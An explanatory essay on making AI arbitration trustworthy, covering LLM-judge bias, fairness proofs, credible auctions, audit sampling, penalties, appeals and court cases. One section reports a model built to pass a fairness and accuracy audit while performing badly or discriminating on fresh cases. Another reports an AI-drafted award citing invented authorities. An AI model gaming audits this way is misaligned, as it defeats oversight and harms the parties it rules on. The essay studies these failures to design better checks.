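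*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes reducing several biases at once by comparing the model's confidence with people's decisions. If a model is 80 percent confident in the longer of two answers, people should prefer the longer one in about 80 percent of such cases. If they prefer it in only 65 percent, the method lowers the model's confidence on similar pairs, which sometimes changes the winner. In tests on five collections of answers, the method reduced errors linked to answer order by a median of about 64 percent, those linked to length by 60 percent, and those linked to answers from the judge's own model family by 46 percent. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average.

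An arbiter's operator would need hundreds or thousands of disputes with known right answers to do the same. Past awards would be a poor substitute because they may contain the arbitrators' biases. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* warns that lower error in each group doesn't guarantee fairness, and that the method may not protect groups missing from the data. The operator would also have to repeat the work with each new model, because *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the effect of length differs between model families.

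Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, as models often do. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, that falls to 81.6 percent, according to the formula in *When the Judge Changes*.

### Which measure of fairness fits a dispute

Researchers who certify models for fairness usually pick a number that an auditor can compute. The most common one, demographic parity, compares how often two groups get the good outcome. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, define the gap in the usual way:

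Δ = | share of group A that succeeds − share of group B that succeeds |

The model passes if Δ is below a threshold set in advance, such as 0.05.

Parity suits a bank that lends to many applicants, but not a dispute in which one side's win is the other's loss. If builders win 170 of 200 cases, they succeed 85 percent of the time and customers 15 percent, so the gap, Δ, is 0.70. Reducing Δ to zero would require customers to win 100 cases, even if only 30 customers had good claims. An arbiter that decided cases by tossing a coin would usually have a Δ near zero. Parity makes more sense between groups of customers. If customers with lawyers won twice as often as those without, the operator should find out why, although the lawyers might be turning down weak cases.

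Individual fairness requires the arbiter to treat similar cases similarly. In symbols,

| *P*(*x*) − *P*(*x′*) | ≤ *L* · *d*(*x*, *x′*)

where *P* is the probability that the customer wins, *d* measures how far two cases differ in ways that ought to matter, and *L* is a constant that limits how much a small difference may change the result. If two files differ only in the parties' names, *d* is zero, so the two probabilities must be equal. A swap test checks exactly this condition, which makes individual fairness the better fit for the homeowner. For two different leaking roofs, somebody still has to decide how similar they are, and the formula doesn't help with that.

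Neither measure deals well with the invoice rule, which would show up more clearly in the arbiter's mistakes. Suppose an engineer inspects 100 roofs and finds that half leak. If the arbiter wrongly rules for the firm on 15 of the 50 leaking roofs, and wrongly for the customer on only 2 of the 50 sound ones, its errors heavily favour builders. But a lawful burden of proof on customers could produce the same pattern, so a reviewer would still have to read the arbiter's instructions to find the cause.

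### Proving that a secret model is fair

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a hidden model meets a measure of fairness, just as it can show that the model produced a ruling. FairProof, a system for neural networks, covers individual fairness. With each decision, it gives the customer a proof of how much her other details could vary before a sensitive one, such as her sex, could affect the result. The homeowner would want such a proof, but FairProof was designed for small networks that take a few columns of numbers, and her file is 10,000 tokens of text with photographs. OATH checks group fairness, using requests from real customers.

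In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) designed a similar check for American banks. They split 32,768 mortgage applications from 2022 into 32 batches and proved the demographic parity gap for each batch in under four seconds. The combined result was within 0.0029 of the true gap in the held-out data. Their model was far simpler than a language model, so an arbiter's operator couldn't expect proofs nearly this fast.

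Uddin and colleagues found that a placeholder code in the mortgage records had distorted the fairness figure, and they fixed this by publishing a rule for cleaning the data. An arbiter's auditor would also need such a rule, because whoever decides which cases to exclude can change the result. The researchers also say their prototype doesn't yet have a separate commitment to the model's weights, and that it picks its test records with a fixed, published value instead of a fresh random number. A dishonest bank could use that value to work out in advance which records the test would use.

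### When the operator knows the test

Luck and colleagues produced a model that passed an audit with over 99 percent accuracy but got less than 30 percent right on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography correctly proved that the committed model did well on the audit data, but the model's maker had seen that data before committing to the model. Statistical tests that compare the training data with the audit data didn't reliably detect the deception. Luck and colleagues obtained similar results with fairness audits, where a model can look even-handed on the test cases and discriminate on other cases.

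They then examined nine published schemes for certifying secret models and found six at least partly exposed. Three of the six had no protection. The papers describing the other three didn't give the full procedure but suggested using public test data, which would leave the schemes open to the same problem. FairProof and OATH were among the three that held up.

The fix is for the operator to commit to the model before the auditor draws the test cases, which must come from a source independent of the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues prove that a model which passes such a test will have the property in use, up to a small error that the auditor can calculate. With 1,000 fresh cases, for example, she can measure a rate to within about 3 percentage points. The operator may learn the cases during the audit, so the auditor can't safely reuse them for the next version.

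An arbiter's new cases can be used to test it for bias. If the operator commits to a version on 1 March, that version can't have seen the cases that arrive in April. Once those cases close, the independent body that holds the committed files could rerun each one with the names changed, for perhaps a few cents a run. The substituted names should include the real names of the operator's biggest customers, because a model trained to favour one particular firm would pass any test that used only invented names.

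### Letting the operator do most of the work

Testing whether the arbiter's errors favour builders is expensive, because somebody has to pay engineers to inspect roofs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how an auditor can leave most of this work to the operator without trusting it. In an interactive proof of proximity, a prover convinces a checker that a claim is close to true, while the checker examines only a small part of the evidence.

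In the simplest version, the auditor picks the test cases, the operator reports the result for each one, and the auditor rechecks a few at random. This works because the operator can't change the total much without lying about many cases. In the swap test with 400 cases, 22 changes favoured the firm and 6 went against it, so the operator would have to hide 16 changes to make the two sides look equal. If the auditor rechecked 70 random cases, she would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one of the lies.

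In general, to tell apart two values that differ by a gap *g*, the auditor alone would have to evaluate a number of cases proportional to 1/*g*². With the operator's help, she needs only a number proportional to 1/*g*. For a gap of 0.05, those numbers are 400 and 20, before multiplying by constants that depend on how sure she wants to be. She still has to collect the full number of real cases, even though she evaluates only a few of them. If a computer generates the cases from a public random number, she doesn't have to collect them, but then she learns how the arbiter treats invented disputes, which may differ from real ones. Couteau and colleagues also assume that the operator finished training the model before anyone collected the data and doesn't change it during the test.

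Honest people may also disagree about the results. The method used by Couteau and colleagues allows for this only if the gap is more than twice the average disagreement. If the operator's engineer and the auditor's engineer disagree about 3 roofs in 100, the auditor can't use the method to detect a difference of 6 percentage points or less. A swap test largely avoids this problem because people only have to check whether the winner changed, not decide who deserved to win.

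## Giving the operator reason to follow the rules

The checks described so far can show the homeowner that the operator cheated. She would be better off if the operator had nothing to gain by cheating. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies how to write rules that people will follow out of self-interest. Most of that work concerns the participants, such as bidders in an auction, and assumes that whoever runs the procedure is honest. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) ask what happens if the auctioneer cheats whenever cheating is profitable and no bidder can detect it.

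### The auctioneer who invents a bid

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to her, because her bid affects whether she wins but not the price she pays. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) gives an example with bids of 10 and 5. The winner should pay 5, but the auctioneer can tell her that the other bid was 9 and charge her 9.

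She has no grounds to object, because she sees exactly what she would have seen if her rival had bid 9. Akbarpour and Li call this an innocent explanation, and they call a departure from the rules safe if it always leaves every bidder with one. In symbols, let *θ* be everyone's private information (here, what the object is worth to each bidder), and let *o*ᵢ(*S*, *θ*) be what bidder *i* observes when the auctioneer behaves according to *S*. If *S*₀ means following the rules, a departure *S*₁ is safe if, for every bidder *i* and every *θ*, there is some *θ′* with the same value for bidder *i* such that

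*o*ᵢ(*S*₁, *θ*) = *o*ᵢ(*S*₀, *θ′*)

A procedure is credible if no safe departure earns the auctioneer more, on average, than following the rules. The second-price auction fails this test, and auctioneers exploit it. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

They then prove that none of the auctions that earn the seller the most has all three of the properties in this table. They assume that there is one object for sale, that the auctioneer talks to each bidder privately, that only the winner pays, and that the bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution, which meets a technical condition called regularity.

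| Auction | Each bidder acts only once | Honest bidding is always best | The auctioneer can't gain by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price (the winner pays her own bid) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending (the price rises until one bidder is left) | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose each bidder acts only once. If the winner's price depended on other people's bids, the same bid could lead to different prices, and the auctioneer could always charge the highest. So in a credible auction of this kind, the price can depend only on the winner's own bid. But then a bidder does better by bidding a little less than the object is worth to her than by bidding honestly.

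An ascending auction avoids the problem because bidders learn about the competition as they go. The auctioneer can still pretend that someone has raised the price, but the real bidder may then drop out and leave the object unsold. Akbarpour and Li prove that this gamble is never profitable as long as the seller's reserve price (the lowest price it will accept) is not too low. Whatever safe trick the auctioneer uses, a bidder's best strategy is to stay in until the price passes her value. An auctioneer with a profitable trick could therefore announce it openly as a new rule and earn more, which is impossible if the auction already earns as much as any auction can. If the reserve price is too low, the auctioneer can profit from fake bids up to the best reserve price.

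### Splitting the difference

An operator that helps two parties settle can cheat in much the same way. Suppose it asks each side privately for its limit, as a percentage of the disputed $10,000. The homeowner would pay up to 80 percent, and the firm would accept as little as 60 percent. The rule is to split the difference, so she should pay 70 percent, or $7,000.

The operator favours the firm and announces 79. It tells the homeowner that the firm's floor was 78, and halfway between 80 and 78 is 79. It tells the firm that the homeowner's limit was 98, and halfway between 98 and 60 is also 79. Each side can check the arithmetic and find it correct, but the homeowner pays $900 too much. The operator could have justified any figure from 60 to 80 this way. Akbarpour and Li describe a similar trick by a middleman who quotes the buyer a higher price than the seller asked for and keeps the difference.

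They also show that cheating gets harder when participants can compare what they saw, because the operator then needs a single story that fits all of them. The firm's floor can't be both 60 and 78. But the firm has just gained $900, and if the homeowner asks, it can say that its floor was 78. Exchanging commitments prevents this:

1. Each side sends the other a commitment to its limit, without going through the operator.
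2. Once both have arrived, each side tells the operator its limit.
3. The operator announces the settlement.
4. Both sides open their commitments.

The homeowner now learns that the firm's floor was 60, and works out that she should pay 70. The firm has to commit before the operator learns her limit, because otherwise the operator could tell the firm, which would then commit to 78. Akbarpour and Li's definition doesn't cover this, because their auctioneer cheats alone, whereas the homeowner fears an operator that is on the firm's side. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) considers an auctioneer who conspires with a bidder before announcing the reserve price. It finds that the ascending auction withstands this and that the first-price auction may not.

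Commitments don't make the parties honest about their limits. If the homeowner had said 70 instead of 80, she would have paid only 65. And if the limits don't overlap, opening the commitments shows each side the other's limit just before they fight the case.

A dishonest ruling on evidence has many more innocent explanations than a dishonest settlement, because the model might have found the losing homeowner's photographs unconvincing. A committed rule, an agreed seed and a receipt for the photographs each rule out some of those explanations. With exact replay as well, the operator can issue only one ruling without someone being able to prove that it cheated.

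### Fining those who don't open

Ferreira and Weinberg's deferred revelation auction uses commitments to get all three properties in the table, except that each bidder has to act twice. Bidders first send commitments to their bids, and the auctioneer forwards every commitment to every bidder. Then the bidders open their commitments, and the auctioneer forwards those openings too. In the simplest case, the bidder with the highest opened bid wins and pays the second-highest opened bid or the reserve price, whichever is higher.

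The auctioneer can no longer see a bid of 10 and then invent one of 9, but it can enter fake bidders at the start and later open only the fake bids that raise its revenue. Suppose the reserve price is 1 and there is one real buyer, who values the object at 1 or 2 with equal probability. An honest auctioneer earns 1, but a dishonest one can commit to a fake bid of 2 and open it only if the real bid is also 2. It then collects 2 half the time and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.5.

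The auction can't stop whenever someone fails to open, because honest bidders sometimes lose their connection. In Ferreira and Weinberg's design, anyone who fails to open instead pays a fine to the winner. If the fine is 1, a dishonest auctioneer still collects 2 from a high bidder, but it collects 1 from a low bidder and pays it back as the fine. It averages (2 + 0)/2 = 1, the same as an honest auctioneer.

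The fine needed depends on how likely extremely high values are. If they are rare enough (the distribution has a monotone hazard rate), a fine equal to the best reserve price is enough. But for some distributions no fine is large enough. Suppose the object is worth at least *x* to the buyer with probability 1/*x*, so that honest selling earns 1 on average. Whatever the fine *L*, the auctioneer can commit to *n* fake bids of *n*²*L*, *n*⁴*L*, *n*⁶*L* and so on, and open only those that the real bid beats. Each fake bid adds almost 1 to its average income. It pays fines only if the real bid is above *n*²*L*, which has probability 1/(*n*²*L*), and then at most *nL* in total, so the fines cost it at most 1/*n* on average. With 100 fake bids, it earns nearly 100 times as much as an honest seller.

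In the homeowner's dispute, at most $10,000 is at stake, so a fine above $10,000 would stop either party from backing out of a settlement by refusing to open. But it would be harsh on a homeowner who can't open because her laptop has died. If both sides deposit their openings with the independent body that holds the operator's files, no fine is needed. Fines are more useful where the participants can't agree on anyone to hold the openings.

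### Proving that a hidden rule was obeyed

Both of these procedures assume that everyone knows the rule. In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026) show how to commit to a secret rule, run it, and prove that the result follows from it. They tell the story of Goethe, who wanted to know what a publisher would pay for one of his poems. He gave his lawyer a secret reserve price and asked the publisher for an offer, but the lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that. Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with a zero-knowledge proof.

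In their simplest example, a seller commits to a price *s*, and the buyer then says she would pay up to *v*. If *s* is no more than *v*, the seller opens the commitment and they trade. Otherwise the seller proves that *s* is greater than *v* and reveals nothing else about *s*.

The seller makes this possible by writing the price in binary and committing to each digit separately. The scheme uses two public numbers, *g* and *h*, drawn at random. For each digit, the seller picks a secret random number *ρ*, computes *g*^*ρ* if the digit is 0 or *h*^*ρ* if it is 1, and publishes the remainder after dividing by a huge prime. The result looks equally random either way. To open the same number as both a 0 and a 1, the seller would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody is known to be able to do for numbers this large.

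Suppose the price is 6 and the buyer offers 4. The seller has to prove that its price is at least 5, which is 101 in binary. It can do this by showing that, for each 1 in 101, the price has a 1 in the same place or in some earlier place where 101 has a 0. The price is 110 in binary. It meets the condition for the first 1 because its own first digit is 1, and for the last 1 because it has a 1 in the middle, where 101 has a 0. A standard technique lets the seller prove that at least one digit in a group is a 1 without revealing which.

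The same method could show the homeowner and the firm that their limits didn't overlap without revealing either's limit to the other. But the proof would have to refer to the limits they committed to. Otherwise the operator could invent a limit of 78 and give a valid proof that 79 is halfway between 78 and 80.

Canetti and colleagues prove that a similar protocol exists for any rule, and that the operator can prove in advance that the hidden rule has a stated property. This works well in auctions, where economists agree on what to prove, for example that nobody gains by misstating what an item is worth to them. For an arbiter, people would first have to agree on a formula for fairness.

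The simple version also depends on nobody having a powerful quantum computer. A seller with one could open a digit as either 0 or 1.

### What the newer results rule out

Banchio and colleagues show that the first-price auction loses its credibility if the bidders don't know what the object is worth to the seller. In their example, each of two bidders values the object at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A seller to whom it is worth nothing should set a reserve price of 1, and one who values it at 0.7 should set 2. Suppose the first kind of seller gets a bid of 5/3 from one bidder, then falsely tells the other that the reserve price is 2. Half the time the second bidder pays 2, and otherwise the seller still has the bid of 5/3, so the seller gets about 1.83 on average instead of 1.67. Bidders who expect this will bid less, so the seller loses by being able to cheat.

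No auction in which each bidder acts only once can both avoid the problem and earn the seller as much as possible. The ascending auction still works, as does a first-price auction whose seller announces the reserve price to everyone at once. An arbiter's operator can easily copy that announcement by sending both parties the same notice at the same time, stating the version of the rule, the deadlines and the fees.

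Ganesh and Zhang (2025), in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*, extend deferred revelation to sales with several winners, which give the auctioneer new ways to cheat. An auctioneer with three identical objects can announce that it has four, as long as one of its fake bidders wins the extra one. Ganesh and Zhang prove that the method still works if the limits on who can win together form a structure called a matroid, such as "at most three winners from each region", but fails for any other kind of limit. They also put all messages on a public ledger, because bidders who only hear from the auctioneer privately can't tell whether it has told everyone the same thing.

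Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, find the same conflict in markets where AI agents buy computing services that share limited capacity. In their smallest example, an operator pretends that the lower of two bids was 6 instead of 5, so the higher bidder pays 6. In the markets they simulated, misreporting bids this way raised the operator's revenue by at most about 0.02 percent of the total value produced by the market, and inventing bidders raised it by 0.9 to 2.2 percent.

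Lovén and colleagues suggest either using public broadcast or deferred revelation, or cutting the operator off from the revenue. Cutting off the revenue fails in theory if the operator keeps even a tiny ownership stake, since any gain is a reason to cheat when nobody can notice. But a modest risk of punishment can outweigh the gain from a tiny stake, so in practice it is much less worrying than a large one.

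In the homeowner's dispute, the operator's revenue would have to stop depending on the firm. If an outside body assigned each dispute at random to one of ten operators, the firm couldn't reward an operator with more cases. A flat fee per case wouldn't remove the dependence, because the operator would still want the firm's next 200 cases.

### How many rulings to check

If operators still have something to gain, somebody has to check their work. Suppose a share *q* of all rulings is corrupt, and an auditor checks *n* of them at random. If every check of a corrupt ruling exposes it, the chance of finding at least one is

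1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If 2 percent of rulings are corrupt, an auditor who checks 149 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one corrupt ruling, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is about 0.049. The auditor needs about the same number of checks whether the operator issues 10,000 rulings a year or a million. If the auditor detects only half of the corrupt rulings checked, the number needed roughly doubles, to 299.

But the homeowner is worried about one ruling, her own. If the operator corrupts only that ruling out of 1,000, then 149 random checks have about a 15 percent chance of including it. To reach 95 percent, the auditor would have to check 950. The auditor can improve the odds by checking the cases where the operator has the most to gain. If all 149 checks fall on the firm's 200 cases, the chance of catching a single corrupt ruling among them rises to about 75 percent.

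Sampling makes sense for expensive checks, such as sending an engineer to look at the roof. Replaying a case takes so little computation that the independent body could replay every one. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate that checking a model's finished text takes about 1 percent of the computation needed to produce it, because the checker can process all the words at once instead of writing them one by one.

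### How large a penalty deters

Let *G* be what the operator gains from cheating, *p* the chance that someone catches it, and *F* the penalty. If it keeps the gain even when caught, cheating pays on average whenever *G* is greater than *pF*. To deter an operator that cares only about its average profit, the penalty must therefore satisfy

*F* > *G* / *p*

Suppose each corrupt ruling brings the operator one more case from the firm, worth $2,500. The operator issues 1,000 rulings a year, and an auditor checks 149 at random.

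| Corrupt rulings | Chance of finding at least one | Operator's gain | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 percent | $2,500 | $16,800 |
| 20 | 96 percent | $50,000 | $52,000 |
| 200 | Almost 100 percent | $500,000 | $500,000 |

A fixed penalty of $20,000 would deter the operator from corrupting one ruling but not from corrupting 20. Once it has decided to risk the penalty, it may as well corrupt many rulings. The penalty should therefore grow with the number of corrupt rulings, and an auditor who finds one should then check all the other rulings.

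The hardest case is a firm that threatens to take its business elsewhere unless it wins this particular dispute. The operator stands to lose $500,000 over a single ruling, and with a 15 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to be about $3.4 million. A small operator would go bankrupt instead of paying. If the homeowner can have her own case checked on demand, the chance of detection rises towards 100 percent and the penalty needed falls to little more than $500,000. The operator could deposit that sum in advance or insure against it. In VeriLLM, participants who want their deposits back must wait a fixed period, so that they can't cheat and leave before anyone notices. An arbiter's operator should likewise have to wait until the time for challenging its last ruling has passed.

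### Why checkers grow lazy

The people who check rulings respond to incentives too. If only one ruling in 1,000 is corrupt, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 99.9 percent of the time. This problem, called the verifier's dilemma, gets worse as checking deters more fraud.

Paying reviewers a bonus for each fault they find deters cheating only up to a point. If a careful check costs a reviewer $100 of time and a share *q* of rulings is corrupt, the bonus must exceed $100/*q* to make checking worthwhile. That is $5,000 when 2 percent of rulings are corrupt and $100,000 when 0.1 percent are. With a fixed bonus *B*, reviewers stop checking once *q* falls below $100/*B*, and the operator can start cheating again. Large bonuses also tempt reviewers to report faults that don't exist.

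The independent body could instead plant rulings that it knows to be wrong among the files a reviewer checks. If 5 percent of her files are planted, and she loses more than $2,000 for each planted ruling she approves, reading the files costs her less than skipping them. Her incentive to read them then doesn't depend on how honest the operator is. The planted rulings must look like ordinary cases, or she will read only the planted ones.

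Wang and colleagues found another solution for replay. Each checker runs the model over the finished text and commits to the numbers it computed along the way. A public random draw then picks a few of those numbers, which the checker must reveal. A checker that skipped the work can't produce matching numbers and loses its deposit. This method proves only that a checker did the computation, so it can't help with questions of judgement, such as whether the ruling answered the homeowner's argument.

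Checkers may also be dishonest. Suppose 30 of 100 available checkers are corrupt, and a public draw picks a committee to decide by majority. A committee of five has a corrupt majority about 16 percent of the time, and a committee of 15 about 4 percent. VeriLLM lets a losing party appeal once to a new committee. Wang and colleagues argue that one appeal is enough if most checkers overall are honest, because only an honest party can then expect to win it.

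### Choosing the arbiter

Parties to human arbitration protect themselves partly by choosing the arbitrator. Institutions often send both sides a list of names, each side strikes out those it objects to and ranks the rest, and the institution appoints the best-ranked person left. Parties could choose an AI model the same way. An experiment in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* suggests that the choice of model would matter.

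Its authors work for or help to run Kleros, a company whose platform uses crowdsourced jurors to settle disputes. They gave AI models 99 disputes between a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange and its customers, along with the instructions the human jurors had used. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the human result. The next version, Opus 4.8, ruled differently from Opus 4.7 in 11 cases, and in ten of those the customer went from winning to losing. If each change had been equally likely to favor either side, the probability of a split at least that uneven would have been about 1.2 percent.

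In one of those cases, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that nobody had used since 2022. The exchange offered no evidence that he had authorised it. The older version ruled for him, while the newer one held that he still had to prove his claim even though the defence was weak. Neither reading is absurd, so a firm that chooses the model may also be choosing who bears the burden of proof. An operator can prevent some of this by stating the burden of proof in the published norms. The sample is small and comes from one company, and Kleros sells an alternative to a single AI judge, but its data are public.

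A strike list would help the firm more than the homeowner, because the firm sees how each model decides 200 cases a year and she has never heard of most of the models. To make the choice fairer, the independent body could keep a list of approved models, admit only those that pass its bias tests, and publish how often each one rules for customers. It should treat a new version as a new model, since Opus 4.8 would have cut customers' wins from 14 to five. The building contract should refer to the list instead of naming a model, because the firm writes the contract and would name the one it prefers.

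### Panels and shared errors

Wolters Kluwer's article also recommends panels of several models, perhaps dozens, to average out their leanings. But averaging doesn't remove a leaning that the models share. The three models in the Kleros experiment all ruled for the company at least as often as Opus 4.7 did. Based on the published counts, a majority vote among them would have ruled for the customer in four to seven of the 99 cases, which is further from the human jurors than Opus 4.7 was alone. The human jurors may have been too generous, but if the models were too strict, the panel wouldn't have corrected them.

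Adding more judges doesn't solve this. Suppose every model misreads the same 10 percent of cases, perhaps because none can recognise a leak in a dark photograph, and each independently judges 90 percent of the rest correctly. One model is then right in 81 percent of cases and a panel of three in about 87 percent, but even a panel of a thousand can't exceed 90 percent. When all the models make the same mistake, their agreement would also make the homeowner's case look hopeless even if it isn't.

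Before approving a panel, the independent body can use test cases with known answers to measure how often its models make the same mistakes. If two models are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only about 4 percent of cases. A much higher figure suggests that they share weaknesses. A somewhat less accurate model that makes different mistakes may be a better third member than another version of the first model.

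A panel can protect against tampering even when it barely improves accuracy, but only if different organisations run its members. The operator would then have to corrupt two of three models instead of one. If it runs all three itself, it can change their instructions as easily as it could change one model's. The operator also shouldn't choose the members, because ten approved models allow 120 possible panels of three, and some will suit the firm better than others. Each side could strike two models before the file closes, and the public random number that sets the seed could then determine which three of the rest form the panel.

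## Contesting a ruling

Even if the parties choose the arbiter carefully, the homeowner may lose and think that something went wrong. Contestability is a party's practical power to challenge a ruling, have it reviewed and have errors corrected. The power has to be practical because a right to object is worth little to someone who can't find out what happened, can't afford to object, or wins the argument but gets no new ruling.

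An operator can offer explanation, transparency or human review without making its rulings contestable. It can explain why the homeowner lost and then refuse to discuss it. It can publish its rule and her file but give her nobody to report a mistake to. It can employ a human reviewer who finishes before she can object, as the human arbitrator does in the American Arbitration Association's system. Not every challenge needs a human. If she says the operator used the wrong seed, a program can settle the question by rerunning the case.

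*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyses responses from people and organisations to the Australian government's proposed AI ethics framework, the first of its kind to make contestability a core principle. The respondents disagreed about what contestability is, but they saw it as a protection for individuals and described processes like those already used to challenge human decisions, which usually have six parts.

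| Part | What the homeowner needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To know that an AI decided, that she may object, and how | The operator mentions a right of review but gives no address |
| Access to the record | The file the model received, the version of the rule and the seed | The operator sends back her own documents and nothing else |
| Specific reasons | A statement that she could show to be wrong | The ruling contains only a line about "weighing all the evidence" |
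| Independent reviewer | Someone who depends on neither the operator nor the firm | The same model rereads its own ruling |
| Deadline | Enough time after the record arrives | The time runs out before the record arrives |
| Remedy | A new ruling, and her money back | The reviewer agrees with her and nothing changes |

She needs all six parts. If each part worked for four out of five wronged parties, independently of the others, only about 26 percent (0.8⁶) would get their error corrected.

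A language model can fake the reasons for a ruling more easily than any other part of it. If an arbiter writes only "The photographs do not establish a defect," the homeowner has nothing specific to answer. She would know to send a picture of the attic if it wrote "Photograph 3 shows a stain on the ceiling, but not that water came through the new roof."

### What users make of appeals

Social media companies run large appeal systems because they remove many posts. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by the researcher Sarah Myers West of 230 users who had appealed and 245 who had not. People who appealed complained that the platform had told them they could appeal but not how. Some of the others said they hadn't known how to appeal or had expected no reply. According to *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), users also reported that they never got an answer and couldn't reach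 a human. Many of these appeals failed before anyone considered whether the post should have stayed up.

Better forms may not be enough. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran a large online experiment comparing several kinds of appeal against decisions to remove content. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made participants see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their appeals, participants objected to the particular decision, but also to the goal of moderating content, to automation and to the system's inconsistency. An appeal limited to whether the platform applied its rule correctly can't address those objections.

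Other experiments have had more encouraging results. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which the ability to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. But in the experiments on AI judges by Chen and colleagues, even brief human review raised ratings a great deal. *Fair and Responsible AI* cites another study in which people who could correct an allocation within their group thought the outcome fairer. Perhaps an appeal helps when people believe it can change something, and few users believe that of Facebook's appeals. The same review reports that people think an appeal less fair if the original decision-maker hears it. The homeowner would probably also think an appeal less fair if it went to a second run of the same model.

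The complaints that Vaccaro and colleagues collected suggest that people should be able to contest the rule as well as the ruling. Kars Alfrink and colleagues argue for this in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022). They want systems to stay open to human intervention throughout their lives, including during design, and they want outsiders to have tools for examining those systems on behalf of the people affected. In the homeowner's case, a consumer association could then object to the invoice rule in February, before the operator commits to it.

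### Scores that nobody could check

From 2011, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with a formula it had never seen. According to *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (S.D. Tex. 2017), software from the company SAS compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average, then divided the difference by its margin of error. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. The district wanted to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. Nine teachers and their union sued the district.

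The teachers knew their scores and knew that they could lose their jobs over a low one, but they couldn't find out whether a score was right. The district couldn't see how the scores were calculated either, Education Week (2017) reported, because SAS treated its code as a trade secret. The district admitted that it never verified the scores and that any teacher who tried to recompute her own would fail. The teachers' expert also failed to recompute them, even with far more access to the code than a teacher would have.

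The constitutional right to due process requires a public employer to tell a teacher why it is dismissing her in enough detail for her to show any error. The court relied on an earlier case, *Banks*, about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court held that the controllers had a right to test the laboratory's urine samples independently, but the samples had been destroyed. It held that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute, even with a chance to question its director. The court in the teachers' case thought that they had an even stronger claim, because drug tests are routine, whereas experts still disagreed about whether the formula measured good teaching.

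The district replied that due process didn't entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business. The court agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but held that the district couldn't use them to decide who lost their job. An arbitration contract could apply the same principle to a model's weights. The operator could keep them secret if it could prove its rulings some other way, and would otherwise have to use a different model.

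The district also wouldn't promptly correct a score it knew was wrong. SAS would have had to recalculate the whole district's scores, which cost money and might have changed every other teacher's. An arbiter's rulings are usually easier to correct, because rerunning the homeowner's case doesn't change her neighbour's. That advantage disappears if the operator adds finished rulings to the documents its software searches, since one bad ruling can then affect hundreds of later ones.

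In May 2017 the court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial, but it rejected their claims that the scores were irrational or too vague, because the constitution lets governments use imprecise methods. The district settled that autumn. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, it agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as the teachers couldn't independently test or challenge them, and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs.

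The teachers only had to show that nobody outside SAS could check the scores, not that any particular score was wrong. A private operator isn't bound by the constitution in this way, so the homeowner would need the same protection in her contract.

### An award with invented authorities

In the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a care home wanted about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back payments from a public health authority. Its contract required notice of a disagreement within 90 days, but the notice came almost three years after the authority's final refusal. A human arbitrator dismissed the claim in August 2025 because it was late. The care home and its association asked the court to set the award aside, partly because they believed AI had written it.

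They found out by looking up the citations. The arbitrator's own reasoning relied on one article, three court decisions and one arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, the reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal publisher confirmed that the arbitration award didn't exist. The health authority objected that the court couldn't conclude that AI was involved without an expert. The judge disagreed, because a civil court only needs to find that something is more likely than not, and anyone could see that the references were false.

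Quebec's law doesn't list the use of AI as a reason to set aside an award, but it does list failure to follow the agreed procedure. The parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten and were entitled to have him make the decision himself. The judge concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and hadn't checked the result. In April 2026, the judge set the award aside and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an award drafted by AI.

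The court wasn't allowed to consider whether the arbitrator had reached the right result. Under Quebec law, even a surprising or legally weak award stands if the procedure was sound. The judge cited a real appeal decision that supports notice clauses like this one, so a new arbitrator may dismiss the claim again. The invented references mattered because they were the only authorities behind the arbitrator's own reasoning, and a party could reasonably believe he would have reconsidered if he had checked them. The judge said a case with minor use of AI, or a false reference on a side issue, might end differently.

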